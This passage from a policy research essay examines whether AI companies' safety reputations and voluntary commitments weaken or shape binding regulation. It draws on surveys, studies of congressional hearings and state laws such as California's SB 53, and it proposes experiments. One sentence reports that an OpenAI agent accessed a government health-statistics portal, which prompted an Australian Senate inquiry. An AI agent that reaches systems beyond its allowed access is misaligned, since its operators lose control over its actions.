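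Outside audits make a company's promise more valuable, but the credibility result suggests they also make it more effective at reducing demand for law. If AI companies voluntarily adopted Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks in their offices, the public might become both safer and less interested in legislation. In the forestalling model, that is a loss only if the audited restraint doesn't last or is worth less than the law people stop asking for.

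People's beliefs about what a company wants from the government also matter. Kim and colleagues list four beliefs that voluntary action can change: how credible the company is, how much regulation is needed, how feasible regulation would be, and how serious the underlying problem is. The effects of these changes can push in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Anthropic publicly asks for laws and warns that AI is dangerous, so it probably affects beliefs about feasibility and seriousness more than a retailer that quietly changes its suppliers does.

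Averages can also hide opposite reactions among different people. In Kolcava's greenwashing experiment, reading about voluntary efforts made participants on the political left, and those who cared most about the environment, less supportive of government intervention. Support rose slightly among participants on the right, but the change was not statistically significant. The political mix of a sample could therefore affect whether a study finds that support falls, rises or stays the same. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, offer a possible reason for the difference. In their survey of 1,677 Swiss adults, people who thought that companies and the state generally cooperate were more favourable to self-regulation. Those who thought that one side obstructs the other tended to want either companies or the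 government to do the whole job. People with this either-or view may see a company's promise as a replacement for a law, while people who expect cooperation may see it as a step toward one. But the survey measured existing attitudes and did not try to change them.

Some of the disagreement may be chance. Several of the effects are around a tenth of a standard deviation, and experiments with a few hundred people per group often miss effects of that size or get the sign wrong.

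### What people think about AI

None of these experiments asked about AI, but opinion surveys on AI consistently find that people who see more risk in it want more regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. Its measure of perceived risk included statements that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. With trust and demographic differences held constant, people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI development and 0.59 higher in support for banning certain advanced systems.

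Bullock and colleagues also asked survey respondents whether they trusted AI companies, whether developers put safety over profits and whether developers could control what they built. Before the researchers accounted for perceived risk, each additional standard deviation of trust in the companies was associated with 0.27 less support for slowing AI down and 0.11 less for bans. After they accounted for it, the figure for slowing AI fell to 0.14 and the association with bans disappeared. We would expect this pattern under the halo story, in which trust in companies lowers perceived risk, which in turn lowers demand for rules. But we would also expect it if people who already fear AI distrust the companies that build it.

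Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report on a larger and more recent survey, which reached 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 5.40 in the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk again supported regulation more, but trust in technology firms had no significant association with support.

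The questions in the two surveys differed. Bullock and colleagues asked Americans about AI companies and about slowing or banning the technology. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries a milder question and measured their confidence in technology companies in general. A person can trust those companies and still agree with Anthropic that AI requires regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg also had each participant choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. Proposals that aimed at people's safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals that aimed at innovation. Having government authorities rather than technology firms develop the rules added only about a quarter as much. People with high trust in technology companies still preferred government, but only slightly. Trust may therefore affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want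 rules at all. If so, a safety-branded lab could make voters more willing to let the industry draft regulation without reducing their support for regulation itself. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan their analyses of trust in advance, so this is a hypothesis to test in the next survey.

These correlations do not test the halo story, because they describe differences between people at one moment, and the story is about what the same people would think if a careful company had no reputation for care. An anxious person may fear AI, distrust its makers and want a law, without any of these attitudes causing the others. People may also come to see the risk because of a campaign for a law. Adjusting for age, income and politics removes only the differences that the survey measured. The questions also covered companies as a group, so the answers can't show how one careful company affects the reputation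 of the rest.

### An experiment on AI companies

To test directly whether one careful company makes the whole industry look safer, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four texts and then ask everyone the same questions. The comparison group should also read about an AI company. If it read about an unrelated subject, the results would mix the effect of the company's caution with the effect of thinking about AI.

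| Group | What participants read | What a halo effect predicts | What a contrast effect predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A description of an AI company, its products and its size, with no mention of caution | Baseline | Baseline |
| Careful company | The same description, plus the company's safety tests, its published safety framework and a training run it delayed | Other AI companies look safer and support for a law falls | Other AI companies look more dangerous and support rises |
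| Joint pledge | The same description, plus a pledge by every leading developer to follow these practices | Support falls further | No careless rival is left to compare with, so the rise disappears |
| Broken pledge | The joint pledge, then a news report that several companies broke it | Support returns toward the baseline | The companies that kept the pledge make the others look worse, and support rises above the baseline |

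The difference between the careful-company group and the comparison group measures the effect of the brand. The joint-pledge group shows how much participation adds. To isolate the effect of breaking the pledge, researchers should compare the broken-pledge group with the people who read only about the pledge, as Kolcava did with the greenwashing article.

Participants should rate the danger from the company they read about, from two named rivals and from the industry as a whole. Without the ratings of the rivals, a halo and a contrast that cancel out would look like no effect. Kim and colleagues' results suggest also asking participants whether they think the company would oppose a law and whether they think somebody is already dealing with the problem.

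The questions about law have to be specific, because Americans already agree so strongly that AI "requires regulation" that a general question leaves little room for support to rise. It would be better to ask about a legal duty to admit outside evaluators, or about government power to block a model's release, and to ask separately who should write the rules. The Swiss project also found that citizens support political rewards for firms that take voluntary action, so one question should cover how strictly a regulator ought to enforce the rules. Half of the participants should answer the questions about law before the ones about risk, because people who have just said that AI looks safe may feel they have to answer the law questions consistently with that.

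Supporting a law in a survey takes almost no effort, but pressure for binding rules depends partly on what people are willing to do. At the end of the survey, the researchers could offer to help each participant send a message to a legislator, for or against the law, and count how many accept.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to name Anthropic. A real name makes the text more realistic than an invented one, but some people in the comparison group will already know the company's reputation and be influenced by it, which shrinks the measured effect. Randomly giving half of each group the real name and the other half an invented one would show how much the name matters. The text about the careful company could also tell only half of its readers that the company has asked for binding rules. If support for binding rules falls among those who read only about the company's caution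 and rises among those who also read about its request, critics would be right about the effect of Anthropic's caution and defenders would be right about the effect of its request.

### How many people it would take

Take two groups of n people each and measure their answers in standard deviations. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5 per cent significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent. Solving for n gives

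n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 392 people per group, or roughly 1,570 across all four groups. Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires 1,570 per group, or about 6,300 in total. If the researchers divide the 5 per cent false-alarm rate equally among three comparisons, the constant in the sample-size formula rises from 15.7 to about 20.9, and each group has to be a third larger.

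The effect on support for a law will probably be smaller than the effect on perceived risk, because the two links multiply. Suppose that reading about the careful company lowers the industry's perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of perceived risk is worth 0.3 standard deviations of support. Bullock and colleagues' figures of 0.49 and 0.59 are higher, but they probably include some people whose fear of AI and wish for a law have a common cause. Support then falls by

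0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations

That would lower the American average on Lundgren and Tallberg's question by about a tenth of a point, from 5.4 to 5.3. If 60 per cent of voters supported a law and opinion followed a bell curve, support would drop to a little under 58 per cent. Researchers would need about 4,360 people per group to detect such an effect directly, or more than 17,000 in total, a larger sample than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in all seven countries. If either link were half as strong, the required sample would quadruple.

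A survey of 1,570 people could therefore find clear evidence that the brand makes the industry look safer and still be far too small to show whether support for a law fell. Multiplying the brand's effect on perceived risk by the effect of perceived risk on support wouldn't solve this, because the product leaves out every other way the brand could affect support. If the company's caution lowers support by 0.06 through perceived risk and raises it by 0.08 by making regulation look feasible, support rises by 0.02. A critic could then be right that the brand makes the industry look safer and that this lowers support, but wrong that the brand lowers support overall. The multiplication also assumes that perceived risk causes support, which this experiment doesn't establish because it randomly assigns texts, not beliefs. Testing that link would take a separate experiment that changes how dangerous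 people think AI is without mentioning any company's conduct.

Asking participants about the law a few weeks before they read anything is a cheaper way to gain precision. If their earlier answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required sample roughly in half. The delay matters because people who answer the same question twice in ten minutes can guess what the researchers hope to find.

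Careless reading, by contrast, makes the measured effect smaller. Lundgren and Tallberg included a demanding attention check, which told participants to ignore the apparent question and tick "Radio" and "TikTok", and 39 per cent failed it. If 40 per cent of participants skim the text about the careful company and learn nothing from it, a true effect of 0.1 would be measured as 0.06.

The researchers should also decide in advance which effect would be too small to matter. With 392 people per group, an estimate of zero is still compatible with a true effect of 0.14 in either direction, so defenders of the company could not fairly cite it as proof that the company has no effect. With 1,570 per group, the range shrinks to 0.07 in either direction.

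### From a survey to a legislature

Everyone in an experiment reads the text, whereas most voters never come across a safety framework. Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants three factual questions about AI, including one that asked for the name of an AI company, to which the answer was Anthropic. Only 23 per cent got all three right. More may have recognised the name, but people can recognise a company without knowing that it has a reputation for caution. If a quarter of voters know of the reputation and it affects them as strongly as in the example, the effect on the whole electorate is 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015 standard deviations, or about half a percentage point of support.

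People who do know about the company's reputation have usually heard criticism of it too. They may have read that Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering or that Khlaaf called its caution a veneer. Bernauer's team addressed this problem by giving some groups only the arguments for the Swiss proposal, some only the arguments against and some both. An AI experiment could likewise show half of its readers a critic's reply after the description of the careful company. If the effect disappears among those readers, a halo is unlikely to last through a public debate about a bill.

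Effects measured a minute after reading may also fade, so the researchers should contact participants again after about a month and recruit extra people because some won't come back. On the other hand, a test that uses a single paragraph could understate the effect of years of news coverage. Neither problem has a complete solution, though repeated exposure over several weeks would better imitate how people learn about a company. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect opinion to change as people experience AI for themselves, so a result from a quiet month might not hold after a serious accident.

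Even a lasting change in opinion may have little effect on the law. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that American policy, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the industry, is the furthest from what their survey respondents wanted, including those in the United States. If legislators can disregard majorities that large, a shift of half a percentage point will not change many of their votes. Public opinion would matter more where voters decide directly, as in the Swiss referendum, or where a few undecided legislators read the polls. Kolcava concludes that organised pressure, such as petitions and campaigns, is a better check on companies than broad shifts in opinion.

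A halo effect on activists and officials could therefore matter more than one on voters, even if it is no larger. Ordinary voters are a poor guide to how these people would react. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, participants with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than others did, but had a stronger preference for government over technology firms. Researchers would have to recruit actual officials, as Malhotra and colleagues did. If one in ten of the roughly 7,400 US state legislators replied, researchers could split them into two groups of 370, which would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, but not one of 0.1.

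## Testing whether the company becomes the expert that lawmakers hear

A legislator can distrust the AI industry and still need one of its companies to explain how the technology works. In the expert-voice story, the legislature has few technical staff, and a company's reputation for caution makes it a witness legislators can invite without embarrassment. The company then describes the problem in its own terms, and legislators consider only the remedies that fit that description. For example, a committee that learns to see AI as a source of rare catastrophes may spend months on safety tests and never discuss liability for everyday errors.

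But academics or civil servants may supply the knowledge instead. The company's reputation may put off as many legislators as it attracts, and legislators may listen to the company's account but reject the remedy it proposes.

Lawmakers' lack of expertise is the best-documented part of this argument. Ban, Park and You (2025) point out in *How Congress Gathers Information* that members of Congress legislate on everything from climate change to health care without being experts. They therefore depend on outsiders. Congress once had its own advisers on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, but eliminated the office after a change of majority in 1995. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's own information then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Finding a good expert takes some expertise,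 so a committee without technical staff may end up listening to whoever comes forward.

### Help for legislators who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) treats lobbying as a gift of information and labour to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. This explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with supporters, which would be puzzling if their job were to buy votes or change minds. A legislator cares about many issues but has too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist specialises in one issue, and can give a friendly office policy analysis, intelligence about how colleagues will vote, and help with drafting amendments or speeches. This help doesn't change the legislator's opinions, but it lets the office get more done on the issue they share with the lobbyist.

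Hall and Deardorff distinguish two forms of this help. If a lobbyist hands over material for a speech the legislator was already going to give, the office saves time and can spend most of it on other issues. But if the lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, the legislator has to assign somebody to develop it, and the more time the office puts in, the more help it gets. Hall and Deardorff compare this second form to a matching grant and consider it more realistic. It draws staff toward the lobbyist's issue and away from others.

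If the theory is right, a company that supports regulation will mostly help legislators who already want to regulate AI, and they will write more bills and push them harder. That is good for binding rules. Opponents can't undo this by lobbying the same offices, because they can't take back research an office has already received. They can only help their own allies. The theory also predicts that legislators will welcome like-minded public interest groups that have no money or votes to offer, since these groups can provide credible research. A safety-branded lab could have that credibility as well as a large company's budget.

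Hall and Deardorff still expect some lobbying to aim at changing legislators' minds, but only when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They think all three conditions rarely hold at once. They may hold together more often for AI than for older issues, because many legislators have not yet settled on a position.

The basic model assumes that the lobbyist and the legislator want the same thing. Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that allies may share a goal but disagree about the policy for reaching it, which gives the lobbyist a reason to mislead. Critics of Anthropic worry about this situation. A senator and the company may both want AI to be safe, but the senator may want a stricter law.

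Suppose a strict bill and a moderate bill would each take 30 days of staff work, and the sponsor values the strict one at 100 and the moderate one at 60. The company offers 20 days of drafting and analysis useful only for the moderate bill. An office with 10 days to spare couldn't write either bill on its own, but it can write the moderate one with the company's help, so the help strengthens the law.

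An office with 30 free days could have written the strict bill by itself. With the company's help, it can now write the moderate bill in 10 days and spend the other 20 on something else. The difference in value between the bills is 40, so if those 20 days are worth more than that to the sponsor, the sponsor will switch to the moderate bill and the help will have weakened the law. An advocacy group could prevent this by offering the same 20 days of help for the strict bill. The effect of the company's help therefore depends on how well staffed the office is and who else offers help.

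### Reputation and access

A reputation for good behaviour seems to help companies gain access to lawmakers. Werner (2015), in *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, followed the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, over 11 years. He compared their testimony before Congress with their political and financial characteristics and their reputations, measured by how much people thought they engaged in socially responsible practices. Firms with stronger reputations got more access. The size of the advantage depended on how politically active the firm already was and on the policymakers' party. Werner attributes the advantage to busy policymakers using reputation as a shortcut for deciding which firms to hear.

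Werner's study is the closest evidence there is for the claim that a safety brand makes a company an acceptable witness, but it doesn't show that reputation causes the invitations. A firm that works on its reputation may also work harder to get invited. Werner also studied general social responsibility, such as charity and the environment, while Anthropic's reputation concerns the product that legislators want to regulate. That could lead legislators to rely more on the company's reputation, or it could make them more suspicious.

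Even a large percentage increase in a company's access to Congress may mean few extra appearances. In Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony*, Jason Ridge and his co-authors count 622 testimonies by representatives of Fortune 500 firms between 2004 and 2014, which is about 57 a year, or one per firm every nine years. If a better reputation raised that rate by half, a typical firm would testify once every six years. Congress probably calls on AI companies more often than on a typical Fortune 500 firm while it is deciding whether to regulate them.

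Reputation can also reduce a company's access to politicians. In *Q&A: Business, Boycotts, and Backroom Politics*, Brooks reports Werner's finding that consumer boycotts can make politicians back away from a company, "at least publicly". For instance, politicians stopped cashing BP's campaign cheques when it faced boycotts after an oil rig fire. The qualification matters for any study based on public hearings, because politicians may stop inviting an embarrassing company to testify but still talk to it privately.

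Anthropic's reputation for caution does not appeal to everyone in Congress. In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI and called his comments panic-inducing (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). If the brand makes supporters of regulation trust the company more and opponents trust it less, it mainly affects legislators who already want a law. It could then influence what they ask for without persuading more legislators to want one.

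### Who testifies before Congress

Ban, Park and You assembled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials were the largest group, at about 25 per cent. Corporations supplied 8.85 per cent of witnesses, trade associations 6.48 per cent, think tanks and universities 8.45 per cent, and nonprofit organisations 7.52 per cent. Corporations and trade associations together sent nearly twice as many witnesses as think tanks and universities, but companies did not dominate hearings in general.

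When a committee is exploring an issue without a bill, it invites relatively more researchers and officials, the two groups that Ban and colleagues found use the most analytical language. Once the committee has a bill, it turns more to trade associations, labour unions and other membership groups, partly to learn how those affected will react and partly to build a case for the bill. A company that wants to influence how legislators understand AI should therefore prefer exploratory hearings, because the legislators have not yet committed to a remedy. At a hearing on a bill, the company's endorsement would mostly serve as evidence that companies can accept the bill.

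Congress also now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did at the peak in the late 1970s, so inviting one company is more likely to mean leaving somebody else out.

Federal agencies collect evidence more openly, by inviting the public to comment in writing. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Business commenters cited less evidence than others did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. If companies were prevailing by overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than anyone else's. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators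 through information.

That counts against a simple version of the claim that the company becomes the expert lawmakers hear, but a frontier developer's main advantage is knowledge that nobody can cite. If an academic lists 50 published papers and a company describes what its unreleased model did last week, counting citations would make the academic look more informative, even if officials remembered only the company's account. A study of expertise therefore has to record what each person proposes and which facts others could check.

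### Interviews, hearings and forums on AI

In 15 of the 17 interviews conducted for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), AI policy experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies officials consider, as an important way that companies influence policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the management of information in nine, and the companies' technical or social status in seven. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with experts in the United States, and none were with current employees of companies that develop general-purpose AI.

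Two of these channels, agenda-setting and status, fit a safety-branded lab especially well. The experts gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of agenda-setting, because it offers officials a ready-made approach to regulation. Status matters because legislators may accept the views of people who build the technology over those of people who only study it. A former congressional staffer also told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone in government. The staffer recalled experts from a cryptocurrency exchange who gave Congress a mixture of useful information and claims that suited the company. A busy committee would have trouble separating the two.

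Still, most of the experts didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The interviewers gave them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered, so the counts measure informed opinion about a prepared list. The counts also cover the whole industry, and if Google and Meta set the agenda just as effectively, Anthropic's safety brand adds little to its influence.

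Personal connections may also help a company get a seat at a policy forum. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's 2023 AI forums. If personal connections explain Microsoft's second seat, a company can get a hearing without any reputation for caution.

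Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Over 15 hours, 21 people testified, including Amodei at the second hearing, in July 2023. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and counts ten of sixteen as industry. Such a count depends heavily on how witnesses are classified. Of the 17 people she lists as testifying at the first five hearings, eight were technology executives. The number reaches ten only if it includes the professors Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach classes as both academia and industry.

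Leach argues that senators adopted three of the industry's beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies have to lead. These beliefs make some remedies look unreasonable. At the hearing where Amodei testified, for example, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said he didn't think a pause in AI development was going to happen. Two of the three witnesses, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for one.

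This pattern is what we would expect if the critics were right, but the transcripts don't show that the companies caused it. One of Leach's examples is the metaphor of a genie out of its bottle, which Senator Cory Booker used at the first hearing and an Nvidia executive used at the third, so Booker can't have learned it from that testimony. Blumenthal may have doubted that a pause would happen because he knew how few votes it had. None of the passages Leach quotes comes from Amodei, so her evidence is about the industry in general and doesn't test the influence of one safety-branded company.

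Companies also reach legislators outside congressional hearings. In September 2026, US senators called for AI rules after Anthropic researchers issued safety warnings (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). In this case, the expertise of the company, or at least of its staff, appears to have increased the pressure for binding rules. The same month, an Australian Senate inquiry asked both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to appear after an OpenAI agent had accessed a government portal for health statistics (Stan, *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*, 2026). A reputation for caution can hardly explain these invitations, since they went to both companies after an incident involving only OpenAI.

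### Five seats at a table

Whether a careful company's testimony helps or harms the case for binding rules depends on who would otherwise have testified. In a hypothetical panel of five witnesses, each witness's advice is scored from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (very strict rules). Four seats go to a rival AI company (2), a trade association (1), a university researcher (6) and a federal official (5). The careful company takes the fifth seat and asks for rules that score 6, so the panel averages 4.0.

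| Who would otherwise have had the fifth seat | Score | Panel's average without the careful company | Effect of inviting the careful company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI company | 2 | 3.2 | +0.8 |
| A second university researcher | 6 | 4.0 | 0 |
| An independent critic | 9 | 4.6 | −0.6 |

The careful company gives the same testimony in every row. If the only candidates for its seat are the other AI company and the critic, and the company would have got it with probability q, the expected effect is

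0.8q − 0.6(1 − q) = 1.4q − 0.6

This is positive when q is above about 43 per cent. A defender and a critic of the company can therefore agree about everything it said but disagree about its effect, if the defender assumes that the seat would have gone to industry anyway and the critic assumes that it would have gone to an academic or an advocate.

Legislators may give the careful company's advice extra weight because of its safety brand. If they count it twice, the panel's average rises from 4.0 to 4.3, which strengthens the case for rules, because the company wants stricter rules than the other four witnesses do on average. But if the other four averaged 7, counting the company's advice twice would lower the panel's average from 6.8 to about 6.7 and weaken the case.

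Averages also don't show which remedies the committee hears about. If only the critic would have proposed making developers liable for harm, the committee won't hear that proposal when the critic loses the seat. A second company opposed to rules might only have repeated what the first said. But one of Wei and colleagues' experts called industry consensus the biggest channel of influence by far, so a company that breaks that consensus may matter more than its score suggests.

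At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei testified with Bengio and Russell. The hearings before and after it each had two technology executives and one professor, which suggests that Amodei's replacement would more likely have been another executive than a third professor. The chair could also have left him unreplaced, or added a seat for another critic, since there is no limit on the number of witnesses. Only the committee's list of candidates could show who, if anyone, would have replaced him.

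### A study of hearings

To test whether the company becomes the expert that lawmakers hear, researchers could collect records of the hearings on frontier AI that Congress and state legislatures have held since 2023. For each witness, they would record the current employer, any earlier job in the industry, the source of funding and, where possible, whether the majority or the minority invited them. People like Bengio, who have ties to both academia and industry, should have a separate category so that readers can see how the results change when they are counted with one group or the other.

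The researchers would then list every remedy each witness proposes, such as publishing a safety framework, admitting outside evaluators, licensing, liability for harm, government power to block a release, or a pause. Two people should code each transcript separately, from copies without the speakers' names, because knowing that Anthropic made a proposal may affect how strict they judge it to be. A language model could do much of the sorting if people check a sample. Tran and colleagues used one to classify sources that simpler rules could not place, kept only its high-confidence answers, and found that 620 of the 623 they checked were correct. Interpreting what a witness is asking for is harder, so researchers should expect more mistakes.

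Next, researchers would look for the same remedies in what legislators did afterwards. Legislators' questions later in the same hearing are an early measure, and the bills they introduce over the next year are a more important one. Researchers would equally need bills and speeches from before the hearing, because otherwise they could credit a witness with an idea that the senator already had, as in the case of the genie.

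| Result after the company testifies | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Legislators drop remedies that they had raised before and that the company didn't propose | The company narrowed the choice, as critics say |
| Legislators propose duties that they had not raised before and that the company explained how to enforce | The company's knowledge made stricter rules possible |
| Legislators propose the same remedies as before | The company was present but changed little |

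To estimate the company's effect, researchers would compare hearings where it testified with similar hearings where it did not. Even hearings of the same committee can have very different panels. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* contrasts a hearing on wildlife conservation bills, where four of the six witnesses came from environmental organisations, with one that the same committee held two months later. The hearings should therefore match on subject, party in control and whether the committee already had a bill, as well as on committee.

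There are probably too few hearings for this comparison to be reliable, which is a serious problem. Suppose a later bill includes outside evaluation after 12 of 20 hearings with the company and 9 of 20 without it. Chance could easily explain that difference of 15 percentage points, because its standard error is about 16 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, researchers would need about 170 hearings in each group. Congress alone is unlikely to hold that many on frontier AI, and several hearings that lead to the same bill don't count as independent cases.

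A smaller study could look for hearings where chance decided who testified. A company's witness may fall ill, for instance, or a vote may move the hearing to a day when the witness can't come. Comparing hearings that the witness missed for such reasons with hearings the witness attended would be fairer than comparing committees that wanted the company with committees that didn't. Researchers could also ask committee staff who else they considered for the seat, which would show whom the company displaced.

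Researchers could also separate the effect of the brand from that of the information by giving legislative staff the same written testimony, attributed for some to a safety-branded lab and for others to an ordinary AI developer or a university. The staff would then list the remedies worth considering. If they list fewer remedies when they think the safety-branded lab wrote the testimony, its reputation narrows the debate. If the lists are the same, the content of the testimony matters more than who gives it.

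### Where the evidence could mislead

Appearing before lawmakers does not show that a company influenced them, and even being cited is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love attributes to the agencies' wish for a record that would stand up in court. Similarly, a senator may thank Anthropic for its testimony and then ignore it.

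Committees also choose witnesses for political reasons. The chair has the final say over most invitations, although the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day. A chair who has already settled on a modest bill may invite Anthropic because the company will praise it. The bill would then follow the testimony and resemble the company's proposals, but the chair's preference would have caused both the invitation and the bill. To guard against this, researchers should compare each bill with what its sponsor wanted before the invitation went out.

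A study of hearings could also miss real influence. Hall and Deardorff warn that looking only for changed votes will underestimate the effect of lobbying, since most of the help goes to legislators who were going to vote the lobbyist's way anyway. Their theory predicts changes in effort instead. For example, a company could leave every vote in a committee unchanged and still determine which of two friendly bills the committee's staff had time to finish. Researchers should therefore measure how many bills a legislator writes, how many amendments they offer and how much staff time goes into both.

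Companies give much of this help in private meetings. Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned dinners, informational events and conversations with staff, and some companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Lobbying disclosures can show that a company paid somebody to discuss AI with Congress, but they seldom show what that person asked for. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, a stronger form of the same help, began as a quiet pitch to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). If companies save their most self-interested suggestions for private meetings, a study of transcripts will make them look more helpful than they are. Legislators could correct for this by publishing a log of their meetings on a bill, along with any text outsiders gave them.

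## Testing whether voluntary commitments limit what the law asks

A company can influence a bill without meeting any legislators if the people drafting it start from a promise the company has already published. The promise gives them wording to copy and suggests that at least one company can do what it describes, though it proves nothing about stricter measures. Lobbyists can then tell a committee that the promised measure is reasonable because companies already follow it, and that anything stricter is untried. If legislators accept this argument, the law will require no more than the company had already promised.

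In the opposite account, companies first try a practice voluntarily, officials learn what works, and a law then makes the practice compulsory, even for companies that never promised anything. Later laws build on the first one. Both accounts predict that the first law will closely resemble the promises, but they differ on what happens to duties that go further than the promises did.

### What companies promised and what they did

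The White House secured eight commitments from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The other five commitments covered rewards for reporting flaws, marks that identify AI-generated content, public reports on new models, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

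*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five averaged a little over half.

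The researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024. Just one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have guarded its weights well and still scored zero on security because it had published nothing about it. The scores therefore measure what an outsider could confirm, which is about as much as most legislators could know when deciding whether to rely on the promises.

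If companies do less than they promise, a law that copies the promise can still achieve a lot. Companies said in 2023 that they would protect their model weights, but requiring them to do so may make them do a good deal more. The shortfall also affects whether advocates should keep campaigning. In the illustrative model of forestalling, voluntary restraint worth 40 was enough to make them stop. If companies deliver only 53 per cent of that restraint, it is worth about 21. The expected benefit of a campaign then rises from 18 to about 24, which is more than its cost of 20.

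In May 2024, companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they judged unacceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories. It considers the Seoul text and a proposal for legislation that Anthropic published in 2025 the two least demanding of the nine. CSIS thinks the Seoul text demands little probably because it was negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The paper also cites a tracker that graded companies on keeping the Seoul commitments, which gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

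### How the promises turned into law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to require safety frameworks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

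In the bill, the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public, so reporting had to be mandatory. This supports the trial-run account, because the legislature used the weakness of the earlier promises as an argument for a law. But its remedy was better reporting, which companies had already offered to provide, and this is what we would expect if the ceiling effect were real.

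New York's RAISE Act followed the same pattern. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports it requires as identical to California's. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York differs from California in giving companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident and in creating an office that can write further rules. The law takes effect in January 2027.

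Both states considered requiring more. RAISE at first required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, CSIS reports. An early version also barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but that provision was also dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final law has no whistleblower protection and sets lower fines than the original proposal. In California, legislators added an outside-evaluation duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The ceiling effect predicts this pattern. But companies would probably have opposed costly duties even without the promises, and CSIS attributes the cuts to industry opposition, not to the promises.

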